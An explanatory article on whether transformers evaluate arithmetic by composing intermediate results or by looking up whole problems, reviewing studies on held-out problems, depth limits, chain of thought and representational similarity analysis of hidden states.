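# Composition or lookup in transformer arithmetic: what internal representations show

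## The two strategies and what each predicts

The value of the arithmetic expression 4\*5+2\*3 follows from the values of its parts: 4\*5 is 20, 2\*3 is 6, and their sum is 26. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can learn to answer 26 from examples alone, without being programmed with the order of operations. The correct answer doesn't show whether the network computed 20 and 6 along the way or memorized the whole string of characters together with its answer.

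*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) compares the phrase "blue sky" with the expression 4\*5 to explain why it takes a question about language and studies it in networks that do arithmetic. A language is compositional if the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. To test whether a network treats English this way, a researcher would have to define the meaning of "blue sky" precisely enough to recognise it inside the network, and nobody can do that. The meaning of 4\*5 is just the number 20. Arithmetic also has no idioms, whereas English is full of phrases whose meaning does not follow from their words. A researcher can therefore write down the value of every part of an arithmetic expression in advance and then look for those values inside the network.

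Russin and colleagues described two extreme strategies. Under the lookup strategy, which they also call holistic pattern matching, the network stores whole expressions with their answers and evaluates no part separately. Under the compositional strategy, it evaluates the parts and combines their values by the rules of arithmetic. In (7+5)/3, 7+5 is a sub-expression, a part with its own value, and that value, 12, is an intermediate result. A network using the compositional strategy has to compute 12 before it can get the answer, 4, while one using lookup doesn't need 12.

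The dispute over whether neural networks can compose is much older than the transformer. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that the vectors inside a network lack the part-and-whole structure of symbolic expressions. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni revived the dispute in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands such as "jump around right" that a network must turn into actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the networks scored almost perfectly on a random selection of unseen commands, but very poorly when they had to produce longer action sequences or combine a word they had met only in isolation with others. Later studies pointed both ways. Hupkes and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the word "compositional" itself. They also note that a scheme that treats every expression as a single part, and assigns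 a value to the whole, does not formally violate the principle of compositionality. In arithmetic, a lookup table would therefore count as compositional unless the definition also required the network to evaluate the parts separately, and checking that requires examining the network's internal representations.

### How large the tables would be

Russin and colleagues searched two trained transformers for intermediate results, using problems whose longest form was (a+b)/c+(d+e)/f. Each of the six letters stands for a digit from 1 to 9, so a lookup table with one row per problem of this form needs 9⁶ = 531,441 rows.

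A compositional solver can use one addition table for both numerators and one division table for both fractions. The addition table has 81 rows, one for each pair of digits from 1 to 9. The sums take 17 values, from 2 to 18, and each can be paired with nine divisors, so the division table has 153 rows. If the quotients are whole numbers, they run from 1 to 18, and the last addition needs 18 × 18 = 324 rows. The total is at most 558 rows.

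The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the 531,441 problems have quotients that are not whole numbers. Only 48 of the 153 divisions have whole quotients, so limiting both strategies to those shrinks the table of complete problems to 52,441 rows and the single-operation tables to 453 rows in total. If both strategies allow fractions, the last addition could need as many as 153² = 23,409 rows, which brings the single-operation tables to 23,643 rows, compared with 531,441 for the table of complete problems. Composition needs fewer rows either way, and the gap widens as expressions grow. Adding "+g" to the end of the form multiplies the table of complete problems by nine, to 4,782,969 rows, but adds at most 315 rows to the single-operation tables if quotients are whole.

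A real network might still be able to hold the larger table. The smaller of the two networks that Russin and colleagues examined had about 44 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is roughly 80 for each of the table's 531,441 rows, though the network also needed them for algebra, calculus and probability. Training data is a tighter constraint than size, because a table of whole problems can contain only problems that appeared in training, whereas a network that has learned the single operations can handle new combinations of them.

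A compositional solver may still look up the results of single operations. Someone who works out (7+5)/3 on paper probably remembers that 7+5 is 12 rather than counting up from 7, but the method is compositional because they then use the 12 in the next step. Finding memorised facts in a network therefore does not show which strategy it follows. That depends on whether the network looks up the whole problem, a single operation, or something in between. A network could store all 9³ = 729 cases of (a+b)/c as units and then add two of the results. It would compose the two fractions, but it would get 4 for (7+5)/3 without ever producing the intermediate value 12. In such a case, the question of composition or lookup needs a separate answer for each sub-expression.

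Knowing the small tables also does not guarantee that a network will chain them. Hupkes and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Liška and others that isolated this step. The researchers gave networks a set of complete lookup tables, so that applying any one table required only memorization, and then asked for the result of applying several in a row. They trained many networks from different random starting points, and only a very small fraction behaved compositionally.

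### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, the units that a fixed procedure splits the text into. The models that Russin and colleagues studied used one token per character, so (7+5)/3 becomes seven tokens; many language models have single tokens for numbers of several digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it might encode an intermediate result such as the 12 from 7+5.

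Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions: at every position it forms a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the layer computes the weights from the hidden states themselves. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Its units are called neurons. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, give a formula for the layer which, at a single position, amounts to

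h′ = h + a + MLP(h + a)

where h is the hidden state that enters the layer, a is what attention brings in, and h′ is the hidden state that leaves. Both components add to the hidden state and neither overwrites it. The sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream, and it works rather like a running total. One consequence is that a 12 computed in the third layer need not displace the 7 and the 5 that went into it. All three can be present in the same vector.

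To evaluate 7+5, a transformer might use attention to bring the 7 and the 5 to one position, since the MLP cannot reach across positions, and then use the MLP to turn the pair into 12. Feng and colleagues divide the work the same way in a proof that constructs a transformer by hand. In their construction, attention copies the contents of earlier positions, and the MLP multiplies, selects between cases, or applies a lookup table. The network evaluates expressions step by step and has lookup tables among its basic operations, so it is an example of the mixed case from the count above.

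Some transformers have two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that produces the answer one token at a time. Russin and colleagues used models of this kind, with six layers in each stack. Most language models have only a decoder. This difference affects where an intermediate result can appear. In an encoder, every position can draw on every other, so the hidden state at the plus sign of 7+5 can hold 12. In a decoder, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The plus sign comes before the 5, so the 12 can first appear at the position of the 5.

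### Why depth limits nesting

A lookup needs one step, however complicated the expression, while composition needs as many successive steps as the expression has levels. The form (a+b)/c+(d+e)/f has five operations but only three levels, because the network can compute both sums at the same time, then both quotients, then the total. In ((a+b)\*c+d)\*e, each operation after the first needs the previous result. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a longer input adds parallel computation but no layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that each hidden state draws only on the layer below, so information travels at most L steps in a network with L layers.

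A network with L layers might be able to evaluate more than L levels of brackets, because one layer could cover several levels at once by some parallel method. Ruling this out takes a proof, and Feng and colleagues have a conditional one. They consider expressions built from numbers, brackets and the four operations, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime p so that every number can be a single token. Their theorem is that for any fixed number of layers L, and any polynomial limit on how the width of the hidden states grows with input length, there is some input length n at which no such transformer gives the right answer to every expression of length up to n. The theorem also assumes that the network stores its internal numbers to a precision of about log n bits, which is a fair description of real hardware.

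The proof compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Another class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. A TC⁰ circuit can reproduce everything that a transformer of the kind just described does in one pass. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if such a transformer could evaluate all of them in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

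The condition is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but still a fundamental open problem. A recent related result does not seem to help. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two algebraic complexity classes, VP and VNP, differ. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

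The theorem concerns only what happens as expressions grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a six-layer network evaluating an expression with three levels. It is also a worst-case result, so a network may fail on some long expressions and still get most of them right. For example, the nesting inside an expression hardly matters if the outermost operation multiplies by 0.

One of the two ways around the limit is to make the network larger. Feng and colleagues note that a transformer of constant depth can solve the task if it is large enough. Attention collects the entire input at the last position, where an enormous MLP approximates the function from inputs to answers. The network doesn't need to compute the value of any part of the problem, so it could use pure lookup, but its size must grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Lookup is therefore limited by network size and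 training examples, while composition is limited by the number of layers.

A transformer can also get around its fixed depth by writing out its working, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the effective depth grows with the length of the working. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with five layers and a constant width can then evaluate expressions of any length, one operation at a time. In experiments by He and colleagues, small trained transformers had to multiply out a long string of elements from a finite group, a task related to arithmetic. Networks that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, from 8 elements to 128, while those that had to answer at once did well only up to a length that increased with the number of layers.

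When a model writes out its working, a reader can see the intermediate results, although the model may also do other work that it doesn't write down. If it answers immediately, any intermediate result, such as 12, has to be produced and used inside the layers, which makes it hard to observe whether the model is using lookup or composition.

### Predictions

If a network correctly answers (7+5)/3 without writing out any steps, and the problem was not in its training data, pure lookup cannot explain the success because the table would have no row for that problem. The compositional strategy predicts it if the network has learned 7+5 and 12/3. Russin and colleagues go further and say that a perfectly compositional solver with a true understanding of the rules could in principle handle any problem that follows them. But a solver that composes answers from small tables has no row for 19+4 if no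 training problem required it. Such a solver will fail on larger numbers even though it composes perfectly well, and it will also fail on problems nested more deeply than its layers can handle. Wrong answers outside the range of the training problems are therefore weaker evidence for lookup than they first appear.

The strategies differ more plainly in what they require of the hidden states. If the network composes, a state that represents 12 should appear somewhere between the input and the answer, at a position that can draw on both the 7 and the 5. Much the same state should appear for (8+4)/3 and (9+3)/3, because all three problems are the same after the addition. If the network uses lookup, the problems are separate rows that happen to share an answer, and their equal numerators don't require them to resemble one another in the middle layers. A researcher may be able to recover the 12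 even from a network that never adds, because a hidden state containing both 7 and 5 already determines their sum. A researcher may also miss a 12 that the network does hold, if it is in a form that the available tools don't detect.

Altering the state gets around much of this. Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the 12 in (7+5)/3 and replaces it with the corresponding state for 15, leaving the 3 alone. If the network divides this quantity by 3, its answer should change from 4 to 5. Under lookup, the supposed 12 plays no part in producing the answer, so replacing it should either do nothing or, if the change damages something else, cause an error of no particular kind. An answer of 5 would therefore be evidence of composition, while a drop in accuracy alone would show only that the altered state mattered for something.

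A real network may fall between these two extremes, and Russin and colleagues expected theirs to. A perfectly compositional learner, they write, would keep the evaluation of each part completely separate, for instance by finishing the numerator before dividing. A trained network might separate the parts only loosely, mixing several intermediate results together at many positions. Changing the 12 could then move the answer towards 5 without reaching it.

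A network may also use different routes for different problems. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate values in the language model Llama 3 (3B) on two-step tasks. The English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers when the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, but the director did not show up when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Results varied even within arithmetic. Doubling x+10 and doubling x+100 have the same structure, but whether an intermediate value was detectable depended on the number added. Across all the examples the model solved, 82% had either a very weak or a strong trace of the intermediate value. The strength of the trace on a task was only weakly related to accuracy, so both routes seem able to produce correct answers.

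Khandelwal and Pavlick call the route without a visible intermediate value "direct", but a direct route need not be memorised. For example, doubling x+10 gives 2x+20, which a network could compute for any x, including values absent from its training data, without first computing x+10. The network would then solve unseen problems but fail the test for the expected intermediate result, a combination that neither pure composition nor pure lookup predicts.

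The same question applies to a single operation. A network that produces 12 from 7 and 5 might have one stored row for that sum, or it might add up rough contributions from many neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and makes matching answers more likely. The second method is neither a table nor the addition rule that children learn at school. It is compatible with composition across several operations, which only requires that the network produce 12 and then use it.

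## What answers to unseen problems rule out

Strict lookup can't answer problems outside the training data. A researcher can therefore test for it without looking inside the network, by keeping some problems out of training and checking whether the network solves them far more often than guessing would.

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) taught a transformer of about 701,000 parameters to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. They trained it on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It added the unseen pairs almost perfectly after fewer than 50 passes through the training set. Multiplication took about 250 passes. They then replaced the answers with random ones, so that the network could only memorize them. After 1,000 passes, it had learned 87.8% of its training set. For this network, addition was much easier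 to learn than an arbitrary table of the same size.

Success on unseen problems doesn't rule out a looser kind of memorization, in which the network answers a new problem from similar stored ones. It might estimate 52+49 from its stored answers to 52+48 and 52+50. Which problems count as similar depends on how the network represents numbers. The answers to 1+126 and 1+127 differ by only one in value, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every digit. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore suspect that their network first converts the binary strings into something like magnitudes, so that neighbouring problems have neighbouring answers.

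Randomly chosen test problems can't reveal this strategy, because almost all of them have close neighbours in the training set. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed the neighbours too. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to add numbers from 0 to 99, but left out all 441 sums in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60. The model had scored 100% with a random split, but with this block missing it was right near the block's edges and wrong in the middle. When they shrank the sides of the block from 20 to 10, the errors disappeared.

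Distance from the training cases explains the pattern better than column-by-column addition does. A solver that adds column by column might also fail inside the larger block, since the training set had no sum with a 4 or 5 in both tens places, but the training set lacked those sums near the edges too, where GPT-2 succeeded.

### The Mathematics Dataset

Russin and colleagues examined networks trained on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of computer-generated school problems. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset with two kinds of test. Interpolation tests contain new questions of the same types and sizes as the training questions. Extrapolation tests go beyond the training questions in some way, such as using larger numbers or longer sums. An answer counts as correct only if every character matches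 the expected answer.

To keep the interpolation questions new, the generator gives any particular question a probability of at most 10⁻⁸. Each of the 56 problem types has two million training questions, so at most 2×10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 2% of the test questions should also appear in training.

Schlag, Fernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, trained the two designs that Russin and colleagues later studied. One was a standard transformer. The other, the TP-Transformer, multiplies whatever each attention head retrieves by a second vector, which is meant to encode the role of the retrieved item, such as numerator or denominator. The aim is to help the network tell (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b). These were their average scores across problem types:

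| Network | Training steps | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 700,000 | 77.42% | 52.00% |
| TP-Transformer | 700,000 | 80.67% | 52.48% |
| TP-Transformer | 1,700,000 | 84.24% | 55.40% |

The interpolation scores are far too high for strict lookup, even allowing for lucky guesses on true-or-false questions. With equal training, the TP-Transformer's advantage was 3.25 points on interpolation and only 0.48 on extrapolation, so a design intended to help with structure hardly helped the network go beyond its training range. The fall from 77% on interpolation to 52% on extrapolation is harder to interpret, because only 15 problem types have an extrapolation version and the two averages therefore cover different mixes of problem types.

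Saxton and colleagues trained a transformer that scored at least 90% both on adding and subtracting several numbers and on multiplying and dividing several numbers. It scored about 50% when a problem mixed all four operations with brackets. They concluded that the network had learned shallow tricks, because bracketed expressions require intermediate values and have no obvious shortcut.

That conclusion seems too strong. On the same mixed problems, Russin and colleagues report about 61% for their standard transformer and 83% for their TP-Transformer, which had more than twice as many training steps. A compositional solver that makes occasional mistakes would also do worse on problems that take more steps to solve.

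Some of the odder failures are better evidence of incomplete rules. The network correctly calculated -34+53-936-297+162-242-128, which has seven terms, but answered 6 when asked to add seven ones. Length doesn't explain the error, because it had trained on sums of up to ten terms. Saxton and colleagues guess that it computed partial sums and used the differences between the numbers to keep track of them, which would fail when all the numbers were the same. It also did well on sums with larger numbers than it had trained on, but failed completely on sums with more terms.

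### Fragments of stored calculations

A network could store pieces of calculations that are larger than a single operation but smaller than a whole problem. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that language models solve multi-step problems largely by matching such pieces. They described each problem as a computation graph, with a node for every value and an arrow from each value to the values computed from it. The graph for 7×49 starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7×9 gives 63, so the final digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7×4 gives 28, and adding the carry gives 34, so the answer is 343.

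At the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of numbers with at most four digits. It was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out its working didn't solve this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

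To test the matching hypothesis, researchers took each value in the models' written working, together with all the steps leading up to it, and counted how often that fragment appeared in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered problems appeared significantly more often. This is only a correlation, because the researchers had no access to the models' internal activations. A network that composes single operations, and has learned the common ones best, would produce the same pattern.

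Low scores on large problems are also ambiguous because, as Dziri and colleagues point out, errors compound over many steps. If each of n independent steps fails with probability ε, the chance that all of them succeed is (1−ε)ⁿ. A solver that gets 95% of one-digit products right and makes no other mistakes would get all nine products in a three-digit multiplication right 63% of the time, and all 25 in a five-digit multiplication 28% of the time. Compounding errors explain the GPT-3 result less well. Near-perfect scores within the training range imply an error rate per step too small to cause a collapse just outside it, so GPT-3 had apparently not learned a procedure that works for any number of digits.

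Later models score far higher than those tested in 2023. *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (AIhub, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who found that OpenAI's o1 struggled with factors of more than nine digits, whereas the earlier GPT-4o already struggled with four. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplications, each asked five times. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. But these seven problems can't exclude lookup, because even the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, could well appear in training text, since its digits run in sequence.

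Models do less well when they must answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models then solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of five-digit numbers. A large model could store a table of all the three-digit products, although ordinary text probably doesn't contain most of its rows. Either lookup or composition with a fixed number of layers could explain the limit between three and five digits.

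Failure can also come from the training method. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes transformers with two to twelve layers that scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard training. Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025), which covers the same study, reports that a two-layer model reached 99% with a different training method.

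### Holding out a combination of operations

A more direct test of composition is to train a network on many combinations of operations, then test it on a new combination of the same operations. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, did this with seven operations on the integers from 0 to 63, written as six binary digits. Most are logical operations rather than school arithmetic. For example, XOR writes a 1 wherever the digits of two numbers differ, and OR writes a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained small transformers on 48 pairs and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair.

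The network receives five numbers, such as 12, 5, 3, 11 and 4, and has to work out which two operations apply. The first operation combines 12 and 5, and the second combines the result with 3 to give 11. Only XOR followed by OR gives 11. The network must name both operations, write the intermediate result, 9, and then apply OR to 9 and the last number, 4, which gives 13.

The transformers averaged 41.8% on the held-out pairs, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% by pair. Gray compared them with methods that predict from similarity to the training examples. A nearest-neighbour method, which relies on the closest examples, scored 0% on every pair. Kernel ridge regression, which adds up contributions from all the examples according to their similarity, averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%. The 0% score is weaker evidence than it appears, because a method that copies the names of the operations from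 a stored example can never name a pair that no example contains.

Another of Gray's experiments makes a stronger case against similarity. Here the network predicts a row of binary cells, each of which becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray hid the correct output for one of them. Changing one cell always reverses the output. Of the other seven patterns, the three that differ from the hidden one in a single cell therefore have the opposite output, the three that differ in two cells have the same output, and the one that differs in all three has the opposite. Suppose each pattern votes for its own output with a weight w₁, w₂ or w₃ that does not increase with distance. The net vote for the correct output is

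−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

which can't be positive if w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. In 47 of 60 longer training runs, the transformer still got the hidden pattern right at least 70% of the time. It could learn the missing output indirectly, because a wrong value there spoils later predictions that do count in training. Similarity between the inputs as given can't explain this. Gray doesn't claim to exclude similarity in every possible representation, since one could always design a representation in which the hidden pattern sits next to the right answer.

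Gray also tested whether the network identified the two operations separately. In 200 problems with the five-number format, Gray replaced only the third and fourth numbers, using values that fitted a different second operation. The network identified the new operation in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operation. When Gray instead replaced only the first two numbers, the network kept the same second operation in 94% to 100% of cases. A network that stored each pair of operations as a unit would not be expected to separate them this consistently.

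The result is still compatible with memorized tables for single operations. Gray built a program that estimates one table per operation from the training examples and then tries every pair. It scored at least 99% on the seven held-out pairs for which Gray lists results. The transformers composed operations much less reliably. They also depended on writing down intermediate results. Without these, accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

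### Different methods with the same answers

A well-chosen test can show that a network does not store answers to pieces of a problem above a certain size. Suppose that 7+5 and 12/3 appear in training but (7+5)/3 does not. A network that stores each expression of the form (a+b)/c as a unit will fail on (7+5)/3, while one that adds and then divides will succeed. If the researcher also removes 7+5 from training, a network that adds and then divides will fail too if it relies on memorized sums.

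When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out additions digit by digit, it became able to solve 42+43, which was in a block of problems left out of training. It still could not solve 47+48, from the same block. That problem needs the step 4+4+1 in the tens column, which no training example contained, so the network was combining small steps and lacked one of them. Hu and colleagues classify this as reasoning from stored cases. But they also define reasoning as rule-based when it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a training set can easily cover, and single-digit additions with a carry seem to meet that definition.

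High scores don't show that a network has a single complete procedure either. It might use one rule for the size of an answer and another for its last digit, and one rule may work better than the other. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that models can get the first digit of a product right while failing on the last, even though the last is easier to compute. A collection of partial rules gets a perfect score if it covers every problem in the test, and a gap like the one with seven ones goes unnoticed unless somebody happens to try it.

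Different methods can give the same answer to every possible problem. A network could work out (7+5)/3 as 7/3 + 5/3, which is 4, without adding 7 and 5. This method works as well on unseen numbers as adding first, so no set of test answers can show which one the network uses. A correct answer to 7+5 on its own shows only that the network can do the addition, and models sometimes answer every step correctly but get the whole problem wrong, which is called the compositionality gap. Finding out whether the network produces 12 on the way to 4 requires examining its hidden states.

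## Comparing distances between hidden vectors

A network that works out 7+5 on its way to answering (7+5)/3 should have similar vectors for 7+5 and 6+5, whose sums are 12 and 11, and less similar ones for 7+5 and 1+2. Russin and colleagues looked for this pattern by measuring distances between vectors. This technique, called representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to study brain activity. Researchers can use it without knowing beforehand which numbers in a vector carry the sum, and can compare networks that use unrelated coordinates. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared the input vectors of numbers in different language models this way, and found that the distances between numbers agreed across models better than the distances between randomly chosen tokens.

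Russin and colleagues used the standard transformer and the TP-Transformer that Schlag and colleagues had trained, without further training on arithmetic. The TP-Transformer is slightly larger, with about 49 million parameters to the standard transformer's 44 million. In both encoders, the vector at a plus sign can contain information about the numbers on both sides of it.

### The TP-Transformer's role vectors

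Each layer of these networks has eight attention heads, which run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which the head uses to average the values. In the TP-Transformer, a head also computes the role vector and multiplies the average by it, number by number.

The role vectors are meant to distinguish (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b), which attention that only adds can confuse. Suppose that in the first expression the position of a attends to b, the position of c attends to d, and a later layer averages the two results. The average contains the same four contributions as in the second expression, where a attends to d and c to b. With role vectors r₁ at a and r₂ at c, and ⊙ for elementwise multiplication, the first expression contributes b⊙r₁ + d⊙r₂ and the second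 contributes d⊙r₁ + b⊙r₂, which are generally different. This argument leaves out the MLPs and the other heads, either of which might help a standard transformer distinguish the expressions.

The trained TP-Transformer used its role vectors for something like this. Schlag and colleagues took 128 arithmetic problems, collected the role vectors from one randomly chosen head in the last encoder layer, and sorted them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into separate clusters. Where one fraction was divided by another, the roles in the second fraction were swapped, so that the denominator of a denominator counted as a numerator. This matches the school rule for dividing fractions, in which (a/b)/(c/d) becomes (a\*d)/(b\*c). A network that worked this way would never need the value of c/d, so failing to find that value would wrongly suggest that the network wasn't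 composing. The problems that Russin and colleagues used don't carry this risk, because none of them has a fraction in a denominator.

### From distances to a correlation

Russin and colleagues wrote six templates, such as (a+b)/c, and generated about 200 problems from each by filling in random single digits. They required the final answers to be positive whole numbers no greater than 20 and spread these answers as evenly as they could. The training data contained problems of the same forms, but none of these exact problems.

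An invented example with four problems of the form (a+b)/c shows how the measure works. The vector at each plus sign has only two numbers here, whereas the real vectors have 64.

| Problem | Sum | Vector at "+" |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1+2)/3 | 3 | (0, 0) |
| B: (3+1)/2 | 4 | (3, 4) |
| C: (3+5)/4 | 8 | (0, 4) |
| D: (9+6)/5 | 15 | (0, 10) |

Four problems make six pairs. For each pair, the researcher calculates the straight-line distance between the two vectors and the difference between the two sums, then ranks each list from smallest to largest.

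| Pair | Distance between vectors | Rank | Difference between sums | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A, D | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B, D | 6.7 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| C, D | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. With n pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a pair's two ranks. Here the gaps are 2, −1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The only blemish is that the vectors for A and B are too far apart for sums that differ by 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the distances matched the order of the differences exactly, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

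Because the measure uses only ranks, the distances don't have to grow in proportion to the differences. But it treats the difference between 1 and 2 as equal to the difference between 8 and 9. This is wrong for people, who find 8 and 9 harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, and it may be wrong for a network too. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) therefore also tests whether the similarity of two number vectors depends on the size of the numbers or on their ratio.

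Russin and colleagues applied the measure to queries, keys, values and role vectors. All gave similar patterns, so they report results only for the queries, mostly from the encoder's last layer. The queries are short compared with the full hidden state of 512 numbers, but they may not lose much of its information, because Schlag and colleagues reconstructed the hidden state almost completely from the value vector of a single head.

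### What Russin and colleagues found

They first measured the distances between digit vectors, which correlated with the differences between the digits at 0.440 in the TP-Transformer and 0.436 in the standard transformer. As a control, they compared the same distances with the differences between other digits in the same problems, for example the distances between vectors at a with the differences between values of c. This "unmatched" correlation was about 0.09 in both networks. Nothing in the character 2 indicates that it is closer to 3 than to 9, so the networks must have learned the order of the digits from the training problems.

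They then compared the vectors at each "+", "\*" or "/" with the result of that operation in the same way. Over all six templates, the correlation was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the standard transformer. When they used the results of the other operators in the same problems instead, the correlations fell to 0.122 and 0.167. The next table breaks down the matched correlations by template, along with each network's accuracy.

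| Template | Operators | Standard: accuracy | Standard: correlations | TP: accuracy | TP: correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a+b)/c | +, / | 100% | .453, .539 | 100% | .315, .565 |
| (a\*b)/(c\*d) | \*, \*, / | 100% | .612, .654, .536 | 100% | .479, .662, .590 |
| a+b\*c | \*, + | 38% | .251, .381 | 92% | .132, .502 |
| (a+b\*c)/d | \*, +, / | 98.5% | .297, .174, .171 | 89.5% | .141, .159, .147 |
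| (a+b)/c+d | +, /, + | 100% | .423, .459, .411 | 100% | .424, .510, .353 |
| (a+b)/c+(d+e)/f | +, /, +, /, + | 98% | .393, .536, .455, .526, .421 | 96% | .410, .610, .405, .566, .303 |

Russin and colleagues describe every figure in the table as highly significant (p < 0.001), but that threshold is easy to reach with this much data. Two hundred problems make 19,900 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each vector appears in 199 of them. The size of the correlations and the difference between matched and unmatched results matter more than the p-values.

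In (a+b)/c+d, the TP-Transformer's vectors at "/" seem to vary with the sum a+b in the first layer and with the quotient (a+b)/c in later layers. This order is the most suggestive detail, because a network that computes the numerator and then divides would produce it, while a lookup of the whole problem gives no reason to expect it.

The networks did not separate sub-expressions cleanly. Vectors at the other symbols inside a sub-expression also correlated with its result, at about 0.2 on average. In (a+b)/c+d, the vector at every symbol inside the brackets was most strongly related to a+b, but also somewhat related to the quotient and the final answer. Russin and colleagues therefore placed the networks between lookup and perfect composition, though the degree of composition surprised them. They suggest that imperfect composition may also explain the networks' poor scores on the dataset's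 extrapolation tests.

Some of this apparent mixing comes from the test problems. If all the digits are from 1 to 9, there are 229 problems of the form (a+b)/c with whole-number answers, and in 81 of them c is 1, so the sum and the quotient are the same number. Even if a network kept the two steps separate, its plus-sign vectors would correlate with the quotient, so an unmatched correlation above zero does not show that composition is imperfect.

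The correlations also poorly predict which problems a network can solve. The standard transformer got 38% of the problems right on a+b\*c and 98.5% on (a+b\*c)/d, which contains the same calculation and adds a division. Yet its correlation at "+" was higher on the first template (0.381) than on the second (0.174). The correlation at "\*" rose slightly, from 0.251 to 0.297. Russin and colleagues did not remove wrongly answered problems from the analysis, so the 0.381 measures how well the vectors track the correct total on problems the network mostly got wrong. The vectors may have encoded the total only roughly, or the decoder may have failed to use it. On (a+b\*c)/d, both networks did well despite weak correlations at all three operators. Either they solved these problems in another way, or the intermediate results were present in a form that hardly affected the distances.

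### What the operands alone would produce

A vector at a plus sign could pass this test without containing the sum. Suppose that attention has only copied the two operands, a and b, to the plus sign, so that the vector there is (a, b). The pairs (1,2) and (4,5) are 4.24 apart, and their sums, 3 and 9, differ by 6. The difference between two sums is at most √2 times the distance between the operand pairs, so pairs that are close together have similar sums. Distances between these vectors will therefore correlate with differences between sums, even though the model hasn't added the operands.

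Operand pairs with the same sum can still be far apart. The pairs (1,5) and (5,1) both sum to 6, but they are 5.66 apart, further than the previous two. A vector that contained only the sum would be identical in both cases. Operand vectors therefore pass the test only in part, but they still score fairly high. Over all pairs of the 81 possible operand combinations, the Spearman correlation between the distance between vectors and the difference between sums is 0.59. Russin and colleagues found correlations of 0.315 to 0.455 for the vectors at a plus sign that adds two single digits. Their problems did not use all combinations equally often, so 0.59 is only a guide to how copied operands would have scored in their test. Still, the measured values are no higher than one would expect from vectors that held the two operands along with some unrelated information.

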